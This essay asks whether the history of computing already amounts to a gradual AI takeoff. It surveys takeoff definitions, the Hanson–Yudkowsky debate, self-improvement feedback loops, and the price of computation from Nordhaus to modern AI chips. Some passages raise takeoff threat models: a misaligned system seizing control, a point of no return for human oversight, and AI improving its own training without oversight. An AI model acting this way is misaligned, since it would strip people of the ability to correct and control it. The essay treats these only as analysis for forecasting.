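# Is the history of computing already a gradual AI takeoff, and how do hardware costs and energy limit what comes next?

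## What counts as takeoff, and what counts as a jump

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from modest to transformative effects, on the world or on its own development. Most writers place it in the future and disagree about how long it will take. Some argue that it started long ago. They point out that engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and that the result was steady growth with no sudden leap. On this view, the AI systems of the 2020s are a late stage of that growth, and the next stage should look much like the last. Much of the disagreement arises because authors define "takeoff" and "sudden" differently.

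### Computation and rates of growth

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of the kind of number computers use for scientific work. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023) puts the speed of the A100, a processor common in AI work, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or a hundred trillion operations a second, and its rental price at about a dollar an hour. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train an AI model, which means adjusting its internal numbers against large amounts of data until it performs well. Ten thousand chips running at that speed for a hundred days would supply a little under 10²⁵ FLOP.

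Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computation used and improvements in software that give the same performance with fewer operations. Suppose a company trains a model with four times as many operations as it used in some base year, and its researchers have meanwhile halved the number needed for a given result. Physical compute has grown fourfold, but effective compute has grown eightfold because each operation is now worth two of the old ones.

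Quantities like these tend to grow by multiplication, so it is convenient to describe them by their doubling time. Something that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and doubles again in another 23 if the rate holds. Growth at a constant percentage rate is called exponential, and its equation is dN/dt = N/T, where N is the quantity and T is a fixed time.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows. The simplest equation is dN/dt = N²/C, where C is a constant. Its solution is N = C/(t* − t), where t* is the date at which the formula gives infinity, a point mathematicians call a singularity. N doubles each time the time left until t* halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 16 years, the next takes 8, then 4, and so on, so N doubles infinitely many times in 32 years.

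No real quantity can become infinite, and the best-known hyperbolic trend, human population growth, has already broken. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to one to two thousand years of population data and extrapolated it to infinity in 2026. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the fit with data up to 2023. He found that a hyperbola with a singularity in 2030 fits the years from 1700 to 2000 well, but that population fell away from the curve after 2000. His corrected curve peaks at around 8.2 billion people. A trend can therefore hold for three centuries and still break a few decades before it would reach infinity.

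World economic output has a similar history, and much of the thinking about takeoff starts from it. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. On average, output had doubled faster as it grew larger, and the fitted model reached infinity around 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman did not take this as a forecast. When he gave the model only the data before a given date and had it predict the next point, actual growth was faster than predicted in the nineteenth century and slower than predicted since 1990. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* casts further doubt on the pattern, because the same kind of model may not predict hyperbolic growth at all when one key parameter is based on more recent data.

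### How fast is a takeoff?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which gave the debate much of its vocabulary, measures takeoff from the arrival of human-level AI to the arrival of superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human in nearly every field. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), a slow takeoff in his sense takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. His definition excludes the whole history of computing before human-level AI, however much computers contributed to their own improvement, as well as any upheaval that weaker AI might cause along the way.

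In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on economic growth during the transition, which needs no definition of human-level intelligence. A takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. In a slow takeoff, people would therefore live for years in an economy growing several times faster than any today before the most extreme growth began. Christiano calls this slow only relative to the alternative, and it could easily count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

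The test is based on a reading of economic history. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* (2017) lists how long each successive doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The earliest took a thousand years, the one ending in 1765 took 200, the one ending in 1900 took 40, and the one ending in 1975 took 15. The next took 20. Christiano acknowledged that growth had been slowing for four decades but still expected it to accelerate again at some point. He argued that extending forty years of slowdown forever is at least as speculative as extending the longer trend.

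Davidson turned the test into a scale by taking the ratio of each doubling time to the next, so a drop from eight years to two is a ratio of 4. He called ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. The simple hyperbola above has a ratio of exactly 2 at every step. In his calculation from Roodman's data, the ratios between 1100 and 1913 ran from 2 to about 2.7, and every one since 1913 was below 2. By this measure, even the industrial revolution was not a fast takeoff. AI Impacts searched the record for periods that would have failed Christiano's test and found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC. In the likelier case, output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, having never before doubled in four thousand years or less. The other case roughly coincides with the beginning of farming, a period for which estimates are sparse. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would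 therefore have a precedent, though an ancient and poorly documented one.

Some definitions don't use output because it is a late and indirect sign of what AI can do. Davidson distinguished a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact. His main measure for capabilities is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that adapting the workplace would be profitable and take less than a year. There must also be enough computing power to run the number of AI copies needed to replace the people. He estimated that the interval would last about three years, even though he expected progress to be gradual and continuous throughout.

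AI's capabilities and its economic impact may not grow at the same pace. Capabilities might surge while regulation and caution slow their use, so that the economic effects spread over decades. Or regulation might keep AI almost entirely out of the economy until a misaligned system seized control, and nobody could have seen this coming from output figures. The share of tasks that AI could automate is more relevant than output, but researchers must estimate it because, as Davidson acknowledged, nobody can measure it directly. Governments publish output figures every quarter, though these may lag behind capabilities.

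### A smooth curve can be steep

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes "continuous" progress from "slow" progress, which people often confuse. Progress is continuous if it follows a single trend, even one as steep as a hyperbola near its singularity. It is discontinuous if the level of capability jumps, or if the rate of improvement jumps while the level does not. In Bostrom's picture of takeoff, capability climbs steadily until AI reaches the human baseline, when the rate of improvement jumps because the AI can now improve itself.

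In a smoother version, the slope steepens throughout, since AI that can speed up research a little should come before AI that can speed it up a great deal. Although this path is called "slow", the essay argues that it reaches human level sooner if the research problem is equally hard in both cases, because weaker systems have been helping for longer. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff may therefore expect powerful AI earlier than someone who expects a sudden one.

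Smooth progress can even fail Christiano's own test for a slow takeoff. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, another forum post, argues that AI might be a trivial part of the economy until shortly before it makes up most of it. Christiano replied with a calculation that assumes AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output then begins when AI output equals human output. Four years earlier, AI output was about 1% of human output, so the total roughly doubles over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output brings the increase to just over a full doubling, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow.

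If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the total first doubles within a year starting when AI output is an eighth of human output. In the four years before that, the total has barely grown. This is a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew exponentially throughout and never jumped. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff by his criterion at 40 to 50%, up from 30% when he proposed the criterion, with most of that probability on cases close to the boundary. He also listed reasons why real growth would be slower than in this model. One is that people and AI are likely to produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone.

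### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies, defines a discontinuity as a jump in a measured trend. It measures the size of a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. A jump of 10 to 100 years is moderate, and one of 100 years or more is large. A jump is also called robust if it departs clearly from a well-formed trend.

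If a metric that doubles every two years suddenly rises 32-fold, it has jumped ten years ahead, because five doublings would have taken ten years at the old rate. AI Impacts subtracts the time since the previous measurement, since some progress was expected in that time. If the last reading was two years old, the discontinuity is eight years.

By this measure, the size of a jump depends as much on the earlier trend as on the event. A 32-fold rise in a metric that doubles every decade would be a jump of fifty years. If the metric doubles every six months, the same rise would be a jump of two and a half years, and a ten-year jump would take twenty doublings, or about a millionfold rise. An enormous advance in a fast-moving field such as computing may therefore not count as a discontinuity. The size of the jump also depends on which curve the analyst fits to the earlier trend. For the steamship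 *Great Eastern*, AI Impacts got around 400 years by extending an exponential and 11 or 13 by extending a hyperbola, which already includes some acceleration.

The measure also misses changes of pace, so a record without jumps is weak evidence that progress has not accelerated. Suppose the metric that doubled every two years begins to double every six months. Each yearly reading then shows a fourfold rise, which would have taken four years at the old rate. That is a discontinuity of three years, well short of ten. After a while the analyst will treat the faster rate as the new trend and find no discontinuity at all, though progress is four times as fast as before.

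### Three meanings of "already begun"

People who say takeoff has already begun may mean that progress has been continuous, that computers have helped improve computers, or that growth or its effects have already sped up. Advocates tend to switch between these claims, even though evidence for one doesn't support the others.

Showing that progress was continuous requires long series of measurements of quantities that people cared about at the time, taken often enough to reveal a jump. If those series are smooth, that is some reason to expect progress to stay smooth. But a constant doubling time would also occur without a takeoff, so decades of steady exponential growth in computing power would confirm that progress was continuous and count against the idea that it had accelerated.

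To judge whether computers have helped to improve computers, we can look at which parts of chip design and programming engineers handed to machines, and how much longer the work would have taken by hand. This help may not change the pace of progress, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, better tools may only make up for the added difficulty. Even with a feedback loop in the history of computing, growth can speed up, hold steady or fade, depending on how strong the loop is.

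The claim that growth has already sped up needs evidence that doubling times are shortening, or that effects on the world are growing faster than before. World output does not provide that evidence so far. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) projects growth of 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. At those rates, output doubles in 21 to 23 years. That growth is slower than in the 1960s and 1970s and far below the 19% a year that Christiano's four-year doubling requires, so by his test the takeoff has not started. AI capabilities may still have accelerated, because output can trail them by years. Checking this requires measurements of the AI systems themselves.

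## The argument that computers have been improving computers for decades

Participants in this debate agree that computers help to design computers. They disagree about whether we can learn much from that record about how the process would run without people.

### Good's machine and Tyler's partnership

The disputed idea of an "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought this process would leave human intelligence far behind. By his definition, the explosion starts when a single machine outdoes everyone, and no such machine was in sight when the programmer Tim Tyler wrote *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening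 Now*.

Tyler disagrees with Good about what an intelligence explosion requires. He argues that it needs only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm, and that people and machines together already make up such a system. When Tyler started programming, he wrote machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor runs directly, for a computer with 32 kilobytes of memory, and he spent much of his time making programs fit. Software now does most of that work by translating high-level languages into machine code and managing the memory. Other tools find errors, run tests and refactor programs, which means rearranging the code to make it easier to maintain without changing what it does. Tyler also says that nobody could design a modern processor without computers.

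He expects machines to take over the rest of the work in the same piecemeal way. He thinks even the departure of the last human programmers should cause no sudden speed-up, because machines will be writing most of the code by then. He expects people to keep reviewing that code, but less often as they come to trust it. He also does not expect machines to reach human level on a particular day. They have been overtaking people in one field after another for decades, so a machine that was roughly human-level overall would be far better than people at some things and far worse at others.

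Tyler's examples show that machines contribute to their own improvement, but not how much faster the work goes as a result or whether the pace will hold. He traces the explosion back to the first animal brains. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the largest nervous systems doubled in size about every fifteen million years, while the processing power of robot controllers doubles every year or two. If this is all one continuous process, it sped up roughly ten-million-fold when engineers took over from evolution.

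### Intel as a self-improving system

Ramez Naam, a software engineer and novelist, made a similar argument in 2010, which Vinding quotes at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Naam holds that superhuman intelligences already exist as large groups of people who work together through software and online stores of knowledge. His example is Intel. Faster chips make the company's own design computers more powerful. Those computers can run more detailed simulations and take over more of the work from the hundreds of people on each chip project, so Intel's chips improve its ability to produce new ones.

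Yet Intel didn't run away from the rest of the economy. Naam observed that percentage growth had slowed at Intel, Google and most reasonably large technology companies. He concluded that positive feedback sooner or later meets negative feedback, which slows it. Naam and Tyler describe the same loop, but Tyler thinks the explosion is under way, while Naam thinks such loops don't have to explode.

However, company growth is a poor measure of the loop, because a firm's sales can slow once it has reached most of its customers, even if its chips are improving as fast as ever. Vinding's better argument is that even the largest technology companies are small parts of a world economy on which they depend entirely. If a million times as many agents suddenly went to work on software, he argues, hardware production and energy supply would soon limit their progress. Further progress would then require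 expanding the whole economy, which people and machines are already trying to do.

### Engelbart's team

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about such loops in a series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the posts with comments by both. "Foom" is slang for an AI very rapidly improving its own abilities.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to spend millions on a set of mutually aiding tools, keep the main improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He said that one type of tool aids another if people use the first when they improve the second. Tools can aid each other in a circle, with A helping to improve B, B helping to improve C, and C helping to improve A. When the circle is short and the links are strong, the whole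 set may improve quickly for a while, and UberTool plans to start such a burst. Hanson thought that these bursts usually ran out soon, and that at most three in history had been large enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool's plan had even a tiny chance.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking, then led a skilled team that worked on the plan for years. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Hanson thought Engelbart had a long head start with the most powerful invention of the century and a team devoted to making tools that make tools.

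Engelbart's team displaced nobody. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his people dispersed, as Hanson recounts in *Friendly Teams*. Their tools don't seem to have made them radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a look at modern software would have helped them much. He argued that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He then asked why anyone who finds UberTool implausible should expect a small team of AI minds to succeed at the same plan.

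Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Cutting and pasting text makes writing easier, but it doesn't help anyone think of a good argument. If Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into struggling with the typewriter, a gain he expected to be 20% would be only 2%. To keep the loop going, that gain would also have to help people invent the next tool, but most inventing happens in the brain, which the mouse doesn't improve. Yudkowsky compared this with an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Applied to its own code, it might become 50% faster, but only once, because it would be no better at finding further improvements.

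Yudkowsky borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. If each unit of improvement leads to k further units, the total is 1 + k + k² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1. The total is about 1.1 when k is 0.1, 2 when k is 0.5, and 10 when k is 0.9. When k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky put k for Engelbart's tools well below 1. He imagined a 50% boost that led to a further 10% and then 1%, which compounds to about 67% and stops.

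A single team also makes little of what it uses. If it creates 1% of the progress it relies on, a 50% improvement in its own work adds only 0.5% to its overall pace. Engelbart had to get his chips and electricity from other companies and could not improve either. Yudkowsky granted that the mouse eventually spread worldwide, through a slow cascade that blended into ordinary economic growth.

Engelbart's failure is good evidence that one team with better tools won't outrun everybody else. It is weaker evidence about whether a whole industry can speed up together, which is the question Tyler and Naam raise. Hanson thinks it quite likely that AI will bring explosively fast growth, and he expects many firms to share in it. Someone can therefore accept his lesson from Engelbart and still expect a takeoff, even a fast one by Christiano's test.

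### Would better computers speed up Intel?

*[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarizes Yudkowsky's claim that if a process that is good at improving other things turns to improving itself, it should either stall or explode, and that steady progress on a human scale is extremely unlikely. The history of computing looks like a counterexample. Moore's law, as used in this debate, is the observation that computing power doubles about every 18 months. Tyler argued in the comments that Moore's law is already recursive because chip engineers use computers.

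Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers in 2008 had to use computers from 1998, or could use computers from 2018 that were sealed so they couldn't copy the designs. If the loop were strong, the old computers would drastically slow development of the next generation of chips, and the new ones would make it many times faster. Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would change by only about a month, from 18 months to 19 with the old computers or 17 with the new ones. Ten years of Moore's law multiplies computing power about a hundredfold, so his guess implies that computers a hundred times as powerful would speed up chip development by only about 6%.

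Tyler could still be right that nobody can design a modern processor without computers. One reader of the debate doubted that engineers could place two billion transistors without the best current processors. But chip design may depend completely on computers and still gain little from faster ones, just as a factory that can't run without electricity doesn't double its output when its electricity supply doubles.

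Yudkowsky guessed that customers respond to proportional improvements in computing power, so Intel spends only what it must to deliver the next one. If he was right, the steady growth came mostly from Intel's investment decisions rather than from computers improving computers, and it doesn't show how a strong feedback loop would behave. But he had never worked at Intel and invited correction from anyone who had, and neither side offered measurements.

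### Taking people out of the loop

Yudkowsky mainly argued that engineers who use computers differ greatly from engineers who run on them. He imagined that Intel's researchers, and everybody else, were software copies of human brains running on Intel's own chips, with robots that sped up in step with the chips. If each doubling of chip speed takes 18 months as the researchers experience time, the first takes 18 calendar months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months, the one after it takes four and a half, and the whole infinite series adds up to three years.

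In his equations, t is calendar time and y is the time the researchers have experienced. Human engineers produce chips whose speed grows as eᵗ. For the copies, chip speed grows as eʸ and also sets the rate at which they experience time, so dy/dt = eʸ. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant. Chip speed is then 1/(C − t), the hyperbola that goes to infinity at a fixed date. The same research record therefore gives hyperbolic instead of exponential growth when the copies replace human engineers.

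This loop passes the test that Intel's loop failed. If the copies receive chips from six doublings ahead, progress becomes 64 times as fast. Delays would also be shorter. A halt in chip progress that would last ten years with human researchers would last about eight weeks with researchers who think 64 times as fast. Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and thought it left out the most important part, greater intelligence, which he believed should matter more than speed.

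Hanson objected that the model is extremely stark and leaves out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky never said how strong an influence had to be to count as strong. Yudkowsky granted that a process that feeds back into itself need not explode and might even run more slowly than before. The outcome depends on how quickly research gets harder, which he discussed at length in a 2013 paper.

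The work left to people limits how much automation speeds up research. If machines do their part of a project instantly and people do the rest at the usual speed, the project runs twice as fast with half the work automated, ten times as fast with 90% automated, and twenty times as fast with 95%. The first five percentage points of automation raise the speed by only about 5%, while going from 90% to 95% doubles it. Machines could therefore take over research at a steady rate for decades, as Tyler describes, and most of the acceleration would still come at the end, which makes a weak feedback loop in the past poor evidence that the loop will stay weak.

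The calculation can also support the opposite conclusion. If a third of the time goes into building factories or waiting for experiments, and AI can't shorten that third, the project will never run more than three times as fast. The conclusion therefore depends on how much of the remaining work is human thought.

Vinding describes the two answers as rival models. In one, human cognitive ability is by far the main bottleneck to technological progress, so once AI surpasses it, the economy might double every few months or weeks. In the other, human thought is one bottleneck among many, along with manufacturing, energy and specialised instruments, and progress roughly follows existing trends even after machines outdo people at every mental task. Vinding favours the second model, partly because people living 20,000 years ago had brains at least as large as ours and almost no economic growth. He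 attributes the later growth to tools and culture.

But the total amount of human thinking has also grown. Vinding himself puts the population of 1500 at thousands of times that of 20,000 BC, which means many more people could invent things and learn from one another. Tools improved as the number of thinkers grew, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. AI could add the equivalent of more thinkers much faster than births ever did.

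Naam returned to the subject in 2014 in two essays for the novelist Charles Stross's blog. *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) quotes the opening of one, where Naam says that the word "singularity" has lost some of its meaning, but that there are good reasons to think a singularity isn't close by any definition. William Hertling, another novelist, summarised both essays in a rebuttal. Naam's main argument against a rapid takeoff was that each more capable mind is exponentially harder to design than the last. He added that the first human-level AI would be no smarter than the tens of thousands of scientists whose combined work had produced it.

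Hertling accepted that an AI wouldn't become superhuman in minutes or weeks, and he added another reason. He imagined an AI that needs 10,000 computers to run and tests 1,000 ideas for improving itself. If each idea takes ten hours of training and two hours of checks, and there is no spare hardware to run tests in parallel, one round of improvement takes 1.4 years. The estimate depends heavily on that last condition, since researchers who can try ideas on smaller systems first would finish much sooner.

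Hertling disagreed with Naam about what happens next. Perhaps a few thousand people at most play chess at the highest human level, but anybody can copy the best chess program, so millions of computers can play at that level. He argued that a human-level AI would spread the same way. If computing power keeps doubling every 18 months, an AI that needs 10,000 computers at first will need 100 after ten years and one after twenty. The same growth could instead let a single copy run up to 10,000 times faster. Hertling called this a soft takeoff, in which one AI becomes a civilisation of AIs within about twenty years.

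Hertling's timetable assumes that hardware keeps getting cheaper at the old rate for two decades, and past prices can help test that assumption. His point about copying doesn't depend on that rate. Intel could give its best chip designer a faster computer, but it couldn't make copies of her. A takeoff could therefore be gradual and still differ from anything in the history of computing, because a company could for the first time duplicate the scarcest input.

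### What slow economic growth shows

Vinding's main evidence is the growth of world output. Machines have been overtaking people at one mental task after another since about 1950. He argues that if human thought were the main bottleneck, growth should have sped up as this happened. Instead, it slowed from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. The world economy has doubled roughly three times since 1960, and Vinding finds no earlier run of three doublings over which growth declined. He considers each of these observations weak evidence against a growth explosion, but fairly compelling together.

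As one of Vinding's readers pointed out, much of the fall in output growth comes from slower population growth, although growth in output per person has also slowed in the richest countries. It may also matter which abilities machines have overtaken. A machine that can plan projects and write programs might replace an engineer, while one that only does arithmetic faster than any person doesn't. Vinding considers this possibility and asks why future gains should matter more than past ones, when the easiest uses of computers probably came first. One possible reason, from the calculation above, is that automating another twentieth of the work matters much more when little is left. This holds only if the remaining work is mostly human thought, so choosing between his two models requires evidence on that point as well as the output figures.

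Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues that world output is the wrong thing to watch. Advanced AI would speed up growth only after a delay, since companies first have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. He cares most about the "point of no return", the time after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could come before growth picks up. He suggests that an AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace most workers but might be worth the price to a political faction that wanted power. Rival governments might also keep their best systems out of the market.

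Kokotajlo cites the European empires as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet growth in world output did not speed up much until around 1850. A reader replied that growth had already sped up in Europe by then. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was already high compared with earlier history, and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the leading countries is a better guide than world output, and that the precedent supported his argument less than he had thought.

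A delay between invention and economic effect can explain why AI systems built in the last few years have not yet affected growth figures. It is a weaker defense of Tyler's argument, because the loop he describes has been running for decades, long enough for any plausible delay to pass, and growth has slowed over that time. The slowdown is therefore better evidence against an explosion already under way than against one still to come.

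### Tests for a break with the past

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes five tests of whether AI continues the pattern of earlier technologies or breaks with it.

| Test | Sign of continuation | Sign of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Forecastability | Simple scaling models still predict performance | Predictions fail abruptly across many fields |
| Self-improvement loop | Systems need human oversight to improve | Systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight |
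| Governance | Audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight |
| Resource constraints | Computing power, energy and data still limit progress | Synthetic data and abundant computing power remove the limits |
| Social absorption | Labour markets, schools and law adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months |

Makrehchi read the evidence of 2025 as pointing both ways. Scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from the resources used to train it, still held. Gains followed investment, and costs and engineering limits still constrained developers. But he also cited the surprising range of tasks that large models could handle and how quickly open releases spread. He expects most uses of AI to follow the familiar pattern, with a small chance of something extreme. He also argues that history contains no true singularity, since institutions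 eventually adapted even to printing, industrialisation and nuclear weapons. The Industrial Revolution permanently raised the rate of economic growth, however, so a transition that institutions adapt to can still be a takeoff.

The tests have no numerical thresholds, apart from the loose contrast between years and months, so two people could apply them to the same facts and disagree. The forecastability test would also miss a takeoff that followed a smooth but steep curve.

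The self-improvement test is the closest to the question on which Tyler and Yudkowsky disagreed, but it might give a late warning. If people withdraw from the work as gradually as Tyler expects, research could become many times faster while someone still reviews the results, and by Makrehchi's criterion no break would have occurred. AI developers would get an earlier answer if they applied Yudkowsky's question about Intel to themselves and measured how much longer their next model would take if their researchers had to use AI from several years ago.

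## The price and use of computation since the 1940s

The debate over Intel used no measurements, although an economist had already traced the price of computation back to calculation by hand. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) covers 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006. Its data include both the decades in which Tyler's loop was running and the century before, when people had no computers to help them, so they can show whether and when progress sped up.

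### From clerks to microprocessors

To compare machines as different as an adding machine and a laptop, Nordhaus measured their computer power relative to a person with pencil and paper. One unit is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. Machines before the Second World War did little except add, so for those he compared addition times. Burroughs, which made adding machines, published one such comparison in 1909, in which a clerk needed nine minutes to add up figures by hand and a minute and a half with the machine.

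For early electronic computers, Nordhaus used formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory and word length, the number of binary digits a machine handles at once. One of these came from Moravec, the roboticist whom Tyler quotes:

power = (6 + log₂ M + w/2) ÷ ((7a + m)/8)

Here M is memory, w is word length, and a and m are the times for an addition and a multiplication. The numerator estimates the information each operation delivers, and the denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For recent computers he used standard sets of test programs that compress files, play chess or simulate the weather.

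Nordhaus then linked these measures into one index. Errors can accumulate across the links, so he checked the index against the original unit. A colleague timed a 1.7-gigahertz Dell on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By those timings, it was 470 billion times as powerful as a person. The index gave 410 billion, which is close enough for a series that spans a factor of trillions. Nordhaus calculated the price of computation by dividing the cost of owning and running each machine by its output, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year.

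By 2006 a given amount of computation cost about one seven-trillionth of what it had cost by hand, after inflation. Almost all of the fall came after 1945. Before the war, the best machines were only ten to a hundred times as fast as a person, and productivity in computing grew by around 3% a year, much like the rest of the economy. A statistical test put the break in the trend at 1944, though the data are also consistent with nearby years. Since 1945 the average rate of improvement has been 45% a year.

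That 45% is a logarithmic rate, which economists use because such rates can be added across years. At that rate, a dollar buys about 1.57 (e^0.45) times as much computation each year as the year before, and twice as much after about 18 months. The halving times below are calculated from Nordhaus's estimates of the rate for each decade.

| Period | Fall in price (logarithmic, % a year) | Time for the price to halve |
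|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45 | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 43 | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36 | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 22 | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 61 | 14 months |

Progress was fast throughout the sixty years, but it slowed for three decades and then more than tripled its pace. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. Part of the variation may come from the mix of machines in his sample. The typical machine of the 1980s had half the memory of the typical machine of the 1970s, as one would expect if personal computers were joining the mainframes. The measured rate also depends on the test. When he compared two benchmarks on the same 30 machines over 11 months, one improved at 24% a year and the other at 38%. The US government's price index, which values computers by their components, fell by 23% a year between 1969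 and 2004, less than half his rate. The broad trend is therefore much more reliable than the figure for any one decade.

It is harder to tell whether the 1940s brought a jump or only a change of slope. The typical device of 1900 to 1939 had about 18 units of computing power, and the typical device of the 1940s had about 1,670. At the preceding period's growth rate of 2.4% a year, that rise would have taken about 190 years. But the early electronic machines were expensive, and the price of a computation fell only about 3.6-fold between the same two periods. Nordhaus's regression can't show which happened, because it allows the slope to change but doesn't allow a jump. He also warned that estimates for the earliest machines differ by as much as a factor of three.

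Computing has grown steadily only since the Second World War. The largest acceleration in the record came when engineers replaced mechanical parts with electronic ones, which raised the growth rate more than tenfold within a few years. They designed the first computers without help from computers, and no one could have predicted the acceleration from the previous century's figures.

### Moore's law and the end of rising clock speeds

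In 1965 Gordon Moore, the research director of Fairchild Semiconductor, made the prediction that became Moore's law. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964, each showing the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component. That number had doubled every year. In his article for *Electronics* (1965), Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975 and the cost per component to fall by 90% within five years.

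Moore later lowered the growth rate he had predicted. People now quote Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months or every two years, and often apply it to computing power, though Moore was counting components. Nordhaus found that computer power grew 18% a year faster between 1982 and 2001 than Moore's law would indicate. The price of computation had also been falling fast for twenty years before Moore wrote, and it fell throughout that period even as engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes and then to transistors.

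For a long time, transistors got faster as they got smaller. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why designers could keep raising a chip's clock frequency, the rate at which it carries out operations. The power a transistor uses is roughly P = CV²f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. If engineers halve every dimension and the voltage, C falls by half, V² falls to a quarter, and f can double. Each transistor then uses a quarter of the power and takes up a quarter of the area, so a chip of the same size can hold four times as many transistors and run twice as fast without giving off more heat.

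Dennard scaling, as engineers call this, broke down in the mid-2000s because transistors leak current at very low voltages even when they are switched off, so the voltage could not keep falling. If the voltage stays fixed while the dimensions halve and the frequency doubles, each transistor uses the same power in a quarter of the area, and a chip of the same size gives off four times as much heat. Designers therefore stopped raising the frequency. The typical clock speed in Nordhaus's sample had been rising by 28% a year and was 1.8 gigahertz in 2000 to 2006. Another twenty years at that rate would have taken it to about 250 gigahertz, but processors still run at a few gigahertz.

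Transistors kept shrinking, and designers used the extra ones to add more processors that run in parallel. This helped a great deal with work that divides into many independent operations, such as most of the arithmetic in training a neural network, but did little for programs that must take their steps in order. A forecaster in 2004 who measured progress by clock speed would have been badly wrong about the next twenty years, and operations per dollar would have been a much better measure.

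### What a dollar buys in AI chips

Nordhaus's series ends in 2006, before companies began to buy chips for AI in large numbers. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated the price-performance of 24 AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025. For each quarter, it divided the total performance of the chips sold by what buyers paid for them. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so Epoch multiplied each chip's speed by the number of binary digits it handles in each operation. On this measure, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years.

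Performance per dollar grew unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest supplier. Rahman (2024) gave a lower rate in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, written for Epoch in October 2024, just as the first Blackwell chips were going on sale. Over ten years, growth of 30% a year multiplies performance per dollar by 14, while growth of 49% multiplies it by 54.

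A longer comparison supports the higher rate. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, an average increase of 49% a year. But both figures use the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real workloads seldom reach. Epoch also priced Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturers, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

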